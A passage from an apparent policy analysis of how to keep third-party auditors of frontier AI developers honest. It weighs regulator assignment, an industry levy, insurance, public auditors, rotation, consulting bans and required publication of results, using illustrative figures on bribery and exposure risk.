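| Rotation | Reporting | Lost knowledge of the developer | The developer picks a lenient successor | Weakly on its own |
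| Ban on side business | Resisting deals | Fewer firms willing to audit | Rewards take another form | Yes |
| Required publication | Reporting and resisting deals | Some risk to secrets | Reports are vague or heavily redacted | Yes |

### Assignment by a regulator

When auditors are assigned, a developer can't replace one that reports a problem. If assignment cut the chance of losing the client from the illustrative 60 percent to 5 percent, an auditor with three clients would do better to be honest whenever the chance of exposure was above about 2 percent, rather than 20 percent.

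Assigning auditors at random offers limited protection against bribery. A developer that would gain billions of dollars from a false pass can still offer a share to an auditor it didn't choose. Random selection makes a bribe harder to arrange in advance, because the developer doesn't know which auditor to approach. But with only about five experienced private evaluators, it could build relationships with all of them.

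A regulator also has to decide how random the draw should be. A pure lottery leaves no room for favouritism, but it gives a careless auditor as much work as a good one. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) suggests that auditors appointed by a public body have a reason to do good work because they want to be selected again. A compromise would be a lottery that gives auditors with better records a higher chance of selection, though with so few audits those records would take years to build up.

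Developers might each ask for the right to reject one auditor, but if all six rejected the strictest one, that auditor would have no work. A developer should therefore have to show a specific conflict of interest or security problem before rejecting an auditor. The regulator could also assign auditors for several years at a time, so that a new team wouldn't have to learn a developer's systems just before a release.

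The body that assigns auditors doesn't have to be a government agency, but an industry body could leave auditors dependent on the developers they audit. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Rubio-Licht (2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body to test models before deployment. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. If the developers controlled such a body, they could jointly drop an auditor that any of them disliked.

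### An industry levy

Under a levy, every developer would pay into a common pool that funds auditors. This would especially help small evaluators, which Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes as vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they assess.

The cost would be small. Brundage and colleagues put the annual funding of the UK AI Security Institute at £66 million, or about $88 million at an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound. Anthropic and OpenAI together were earning about $105 billion a year by the end of July 2026. To raise the institute's whole budget from these two companies, a levy would have to take

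$88 million / $105 billion = 0.084 percent of revenue,

or 84 cents for every $1,000. Ten such institutes would cost 0.84 percent. The calculation leaves out the other signatories of the Accord, whose contributions would lower the rate. The burden has also become lighter as the industry has grown. The same budget would have taken about 0.35 percent of the $25 billion that Stein and colleagues give as the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024.

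Newcomers would also pay less under a levy based on revenue than they would in ordinary audit fees. At 0.084 percent, a developer with sales of $100 million would pay about $84,000 a year, compared with the illustrative $20 million for its own audit. The leaders would in effect subsidise audits of their smaller rivals, which would reduce the risk that compulsory audits increase market concentration. But legislators would have to decide what counts as AI revenue at companies such as Google and Meta, which earn most of their money from other products.

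The pool doesn't solve the problem if each developer can still choose which auditor gets the money. An auditor that reported a fault would lose its share of the pool just as it would have lost a fee. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about Gujarat, where plants could still have looked for a lenient auditor if auditors had been paid centrally but not assigned. A levy therefore has to be combined with assignment or some other limit on developers' choice.

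A levy is also weaker when there are few developers, because one of them may provide most of the money. In this example, Anthropic would provide about 62 percent. It couldn't refuse to pay a compulsory levy, but it could lobby for a lower rate after a harsh report. Fixing the rate in law for several years would help, as would a reserve large enough to keep auditors working if a developer's revenue fell sharply.

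Brundage and colleagues also mention that businesses using AI in high-stakes work could pay for audits. These customers want accurate information, and some evidence from credit ratings suggests that who pays matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. But each customer would prefer others to pay for an audit that benefits everyone, so voluntary payments would probably raise too little. Brundage and colleagues do not yet recommend a payment model because there is so little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

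### Payment by insurers

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has its own reason to look for faults and take them seriously. The AI Frontiers essay against letting developers hire their own referees, republished by the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, argues that mandatory liability insurance would make insurers risk their own capital on their assessments. The institute also points out that once an insurer has sold a policy, it profits from every accident it prevents. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and use devices that record how customers drive.

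Some insurers may still spend too little on audits. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) models a different kind of AI insurance, in which good and bad providers may pay the same rate. Good providers then overpay, and using an audit to tell them from bad ones would reduce the insurer's profit. In this case, an insurer acting alone pays for no auditing, although it and the provider would jointly gain from some.

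Cyber insurance gives another reason for doubt. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify what customers told it about their security. The Institute for Law and AI says insurers also lacked data because companies did not have to report most incidents. Insurers of frontier AI have even fewer comparable accidents to learn from.

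With six developers, an insurer would learn very little from claims. If each developer has a 1 percent chance per year of causing a disaster, there is a 55 percent chance that none of them causes one in a decade. If the insurer has underestimated the danger and the true chance is 2 percent, there is still a 30 percent chance of ten years without a claim, so a careless insurer could look successful for a long time.

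Premiums from only six developers also spread the risk badly. As an illustration, if a disaster cost $20 billion and each developer had a 1 percent chance of causing one each year, fair premiums would total $1.2 billion a year, and a single claim would equal nearly 17 years of premiums. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts the limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion. An insurer with that limit would bear only a tenth of the loss from a $200 billion catastrophe and would have too little reason to prevent the rest.

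Trout accepts that ordinary insurance leaves out the most important risks, but thinks a carefully designed insurance mandate could cover them. The mandate would encourage the formation of one specialised insurer for a few major developers, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. Developers could not meet the requirement with a "pure captive", an insurer that a company owns to cover itself. With only one insurer, developers could not shop around for the easiest terms. The insurer would also keep more of the benefit of its safety research, which competitors might otherwise copy.

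In a mutual insurer with six equal members, each would pay about a sixth of the cost of a rival's accident, so each would want strict audits of the others. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, 2026) adds that members would review one another's incidents and pool safety research. This arrangement could give companies with valuable secrets a reason to accept outside scrutiny. But the members would own the body that audits them, and might agree on easy standards or use the body to exclude newcomers. Trout and Dattani work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could benefit from more demand for AI insurance.

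Nuclear power is a partial precedent for shared liability. A rule added in 1975 requires American operators to share the costs of a major accident that exceed the plant's own insurance. Trout notes that operators still did not create an effective body to police themselves until after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Shared liability alone may therefore not be enough if members pay only after a disaster.

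Other schemes would raise more money to cover extreme losses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors receive regular payments but can lose their money if a defined disaster happens. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government scheme that would charge developers according to their risk. Neither could compensate anyone for human extinction, and Trout acknowledges that governments can't cover existential risks. Insurance money may usefully pay for audits of common or moderately large risks, but audits for the worst outcomes need an auditor whose incentives don't depend on future claims.

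### Public auditors

A government could employ the auditors itself. They would then not risk losing a fee by criticising a developer, and the government could give them the security clearances they need to work with dangerous information. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing systems, mostly in the United States, and found that public bodies tended to do more of the auditing when the risks were severe or uncertain and when a few firms held most of the market. Public bodies were most involved in aviation and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, while private auditors did most of the work in accounting and for radio devices.

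The study describes who audits in practice and does not show that public auditors do better work. Its figure for AI concentration, an HHI of 1,875, is also an assumption, based on a hypothetical market in which two firms have 25 percent each and four have 12.5 percent each. Still, concentration may favour public auditing, because government agencies are often slow to expand and a market with few developers needs fewer audits.

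Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies, or experts they appoint, directly test models for the gravest risks, especially when this requires access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors could handle the more routine work under public supervision, such as checking a company's risk management or running standard benchmarks. Stein and colleagues recommend funding the system with both public money and industry fees.

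They estimate that a country such as the United States would need hundreds of public auditors. To get there, they adjusted the staff of other regulators to the size of the AI industry in 2024:

| Area | Actual audit staff | Staff scaled to the 2024 AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
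| Accounting | fewer than 30 | fewer than 30 |

Stein and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are rough. If staff kept pace with revenue, the aviation estimate would now be about 2,500 to 3,800, based only on Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales. But a developer that doubles its sales doesn't necessarily need twice as many auditors, so counting developers and risks is more informative. Stein and colleagues expect that gathering evidence about a single threat may take up to a dozen auditors. If six developers each needed 12 auditors per threat for four threats, the total would be 288.

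The UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff. A new agency with three times its budget would cost about 0.25 percent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Staffing it would be harder. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on third-party safety evaluation of frontier AI, including those at government institutes. If the agency hired 288 of them, few would be left for anyone else, and developers could outbid it for the best ones.

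Public auditors can also become too trusting of the companies they audit. The US Federal Aviation Administration has far more audit staff than any AI institute, but its oversight of aircraft manufacturers still lapsed. A large staff helps only if auditors have the right to inspect models and a regulator acts on what they find.

### Several auditors and rotation

Several auditors can expose one another's mistakes and false passes, but only if their work overlaps. Complete overlap is unrealistic for now, because assigning two teams of 12 to each of four threats at each of six developers would take 576 people, probably more than the whole field employs. A better use of scarce staff would be one full audit of each developer, repeat checks on a random sample of tests, and a second full team only for the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons.

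Rotation requires a developer to change auditors after a fixed period, which limits how much an auditor can lose by being honest. Under a three-year limit, an auditor that reports a problem in the first year may lose two more years of fees, but in the final year it would lose the client anyway. The next auditor may also discover what the last one hid. In the illustrative case, a 20 percent chance of discovery could be enough by itself to keep an auditor with three clients honest.

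Rotating auditors is not enough on its own, and it works best when the regulator chooses the next auditor. Under Gujarat's old system, a firm could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, yet auditors still falsely passed 29 percent of readings. A lenient firm that left one plant could expect others to hire it. This problem may be worse with six AI developers, because an auditor that leaves one has only five other possible clients, all of which can find out how strict it was.

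The drawback of rotating auditors is that a new one might need months to understand a developer's training methods and internal decisions, and could miss faults that its predecessor would have found. Staggering the changes would reduce this loss of knowledge, for example by replacing the cybersecurity team one year and the biological risks team the next. Congress considered mandatory rotation for financial auditors after the Enron scandal, but did not adopt it, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour.

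### Bans on side business

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) calls acting as both auditor and consultant a serious conflict of interest. A ban on doing both would stop developers from disguising bribes as consulting contracts, and would leave honest auditors with less business to lose. It would mainly affect large consulting and cybersecurity firms, some of which might decide that selling services to developers was worth more than auditing them.

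A ban on consulting by auditors should cover only sales to frontier developers. Consulting for hospitals or banks makes an auditor less dependent on AI developers, so banning that too would do harm. If a regulator assigns the auditors, the ban should cover all six frontier developers, because an auditor might hope for consulting work from a developer it will audit next year. Six companies are easy to list and monitor, but a consulting firm that wanted to audit one of them would have to give up consulting for all six.

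Evidence from credit ratings suggests that separating commercial work from assessment can also help within a firm. Duflo and colleagues cite research on one agency whose internal surveillance team judged complex debt more accurately than its more commercially minded ratings team. But an internal barrier is weaker than a ban because both teams still work for the same owners.

A developer can also reward an auditor by hiring its staff. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and audit organisations. In such a small field, a long period would exclude many of the best candidates, while a short one might do little to discourage someone who expects a very large salary. Even under a ban on side business, a developer could also reward an auditor with access to its models, so the law would have to guarantee access too.

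### Required publication

Publishing an auditor's conclusions makes it easier to blame the auditor when someone discovers a problem it hid. In the earlier example, a false pass had only a 15 percent chance of exposure, partly because outsiders who learned of the problem had only a 50 percent chance of learning that the auditor had issued a pass. If the auditor's conclusion were always public, the chance of exposure would double to 30 percent. That is above the 20 percent needed to keep an auditor with three clients honest, but below the 46 percent needed to prevent the bribe in the example.

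Publishing an audit's conclusion carries little risk, but the evidence behind it may contain trade secrets or help attackers. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. A developer could then hide embarrassing findings by calling them sensitive. As a safeguard, the auditor could read the full version and state publicly whether the redactions are reasonable, as METR has done with a developer's safety report.

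Even an unredacted report can be too vague to hold anyone responsible. "The controls operated as intended" is hard to disprove, whereas another tester can check "the model failed to help with any of 200 dangerous tasks." A publication rule should therefore require the auditor to state what it tested, what access it had and when its conclusions stop applying. Having only a few developers gives the public less to compare, but it also means journalists and researchers can feasibly read every report.

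### Expertise, security and government capture

An auditor assigned by lottery may know less about the subject than one the developer would have chosen. A specialist in biological risks could easily be sent to inspect cybersecurity. The regulator can avoid this by running a separate draw for each subject, and Brundage and colleagues suggest an accreditation programme with endorsements for particular specialties. Auditors could also form consortia to cover gaps in their knowledge. But if only two organisations can assess a certain danger, the draw has only two possible results. Until the field grows, the regulator may have to draw from a small pool of auditors and use government testers as well.

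More auditors also mean more people who could leak a model or its secrets. If, for illustration, each organisation had a 2 percent chance of a serious leak per year, using three instead of one would raise the total risk from 2 to about 6 percent. However, auditors don't all need the same access. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. A second auditor could repeat selected tests without receiving a copy of the model. These precautions reduce the risk of leaks, but they slow the work and can prevent auditors from discussing their findings.

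Governments can be captured too. They may depend on developers for military technology or economic growth, and Trout observes that American administrations of both parties increasingly treat the industry as critical to national security. Officials might also choose auditors for political reasons. Curi reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many of its members worry about disasters caused by AI. A government's view of the movement could lead it to exclude competent evaluators or their critics.

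Giving different powers to different bodies makes capture harder. Legislators could set the levy, an independent body could set and publish the accreditation criteria, and a lottery could assign the work. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms. It could revoke accreditation, and its standards would need final government approval. Developers would still lobby these bodies, but would have to win over more than one official to get a lenient auditor.

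Other countries could be a further check. In July 2025 Singapore, Japan, the United Kingdom and six other members of an international network of government AI testers announced a joint evaluation of AI agents. If an American regulator ignored a serious fault, foreign testers might still find it and report it publicly, as long as developers gave them enough access.
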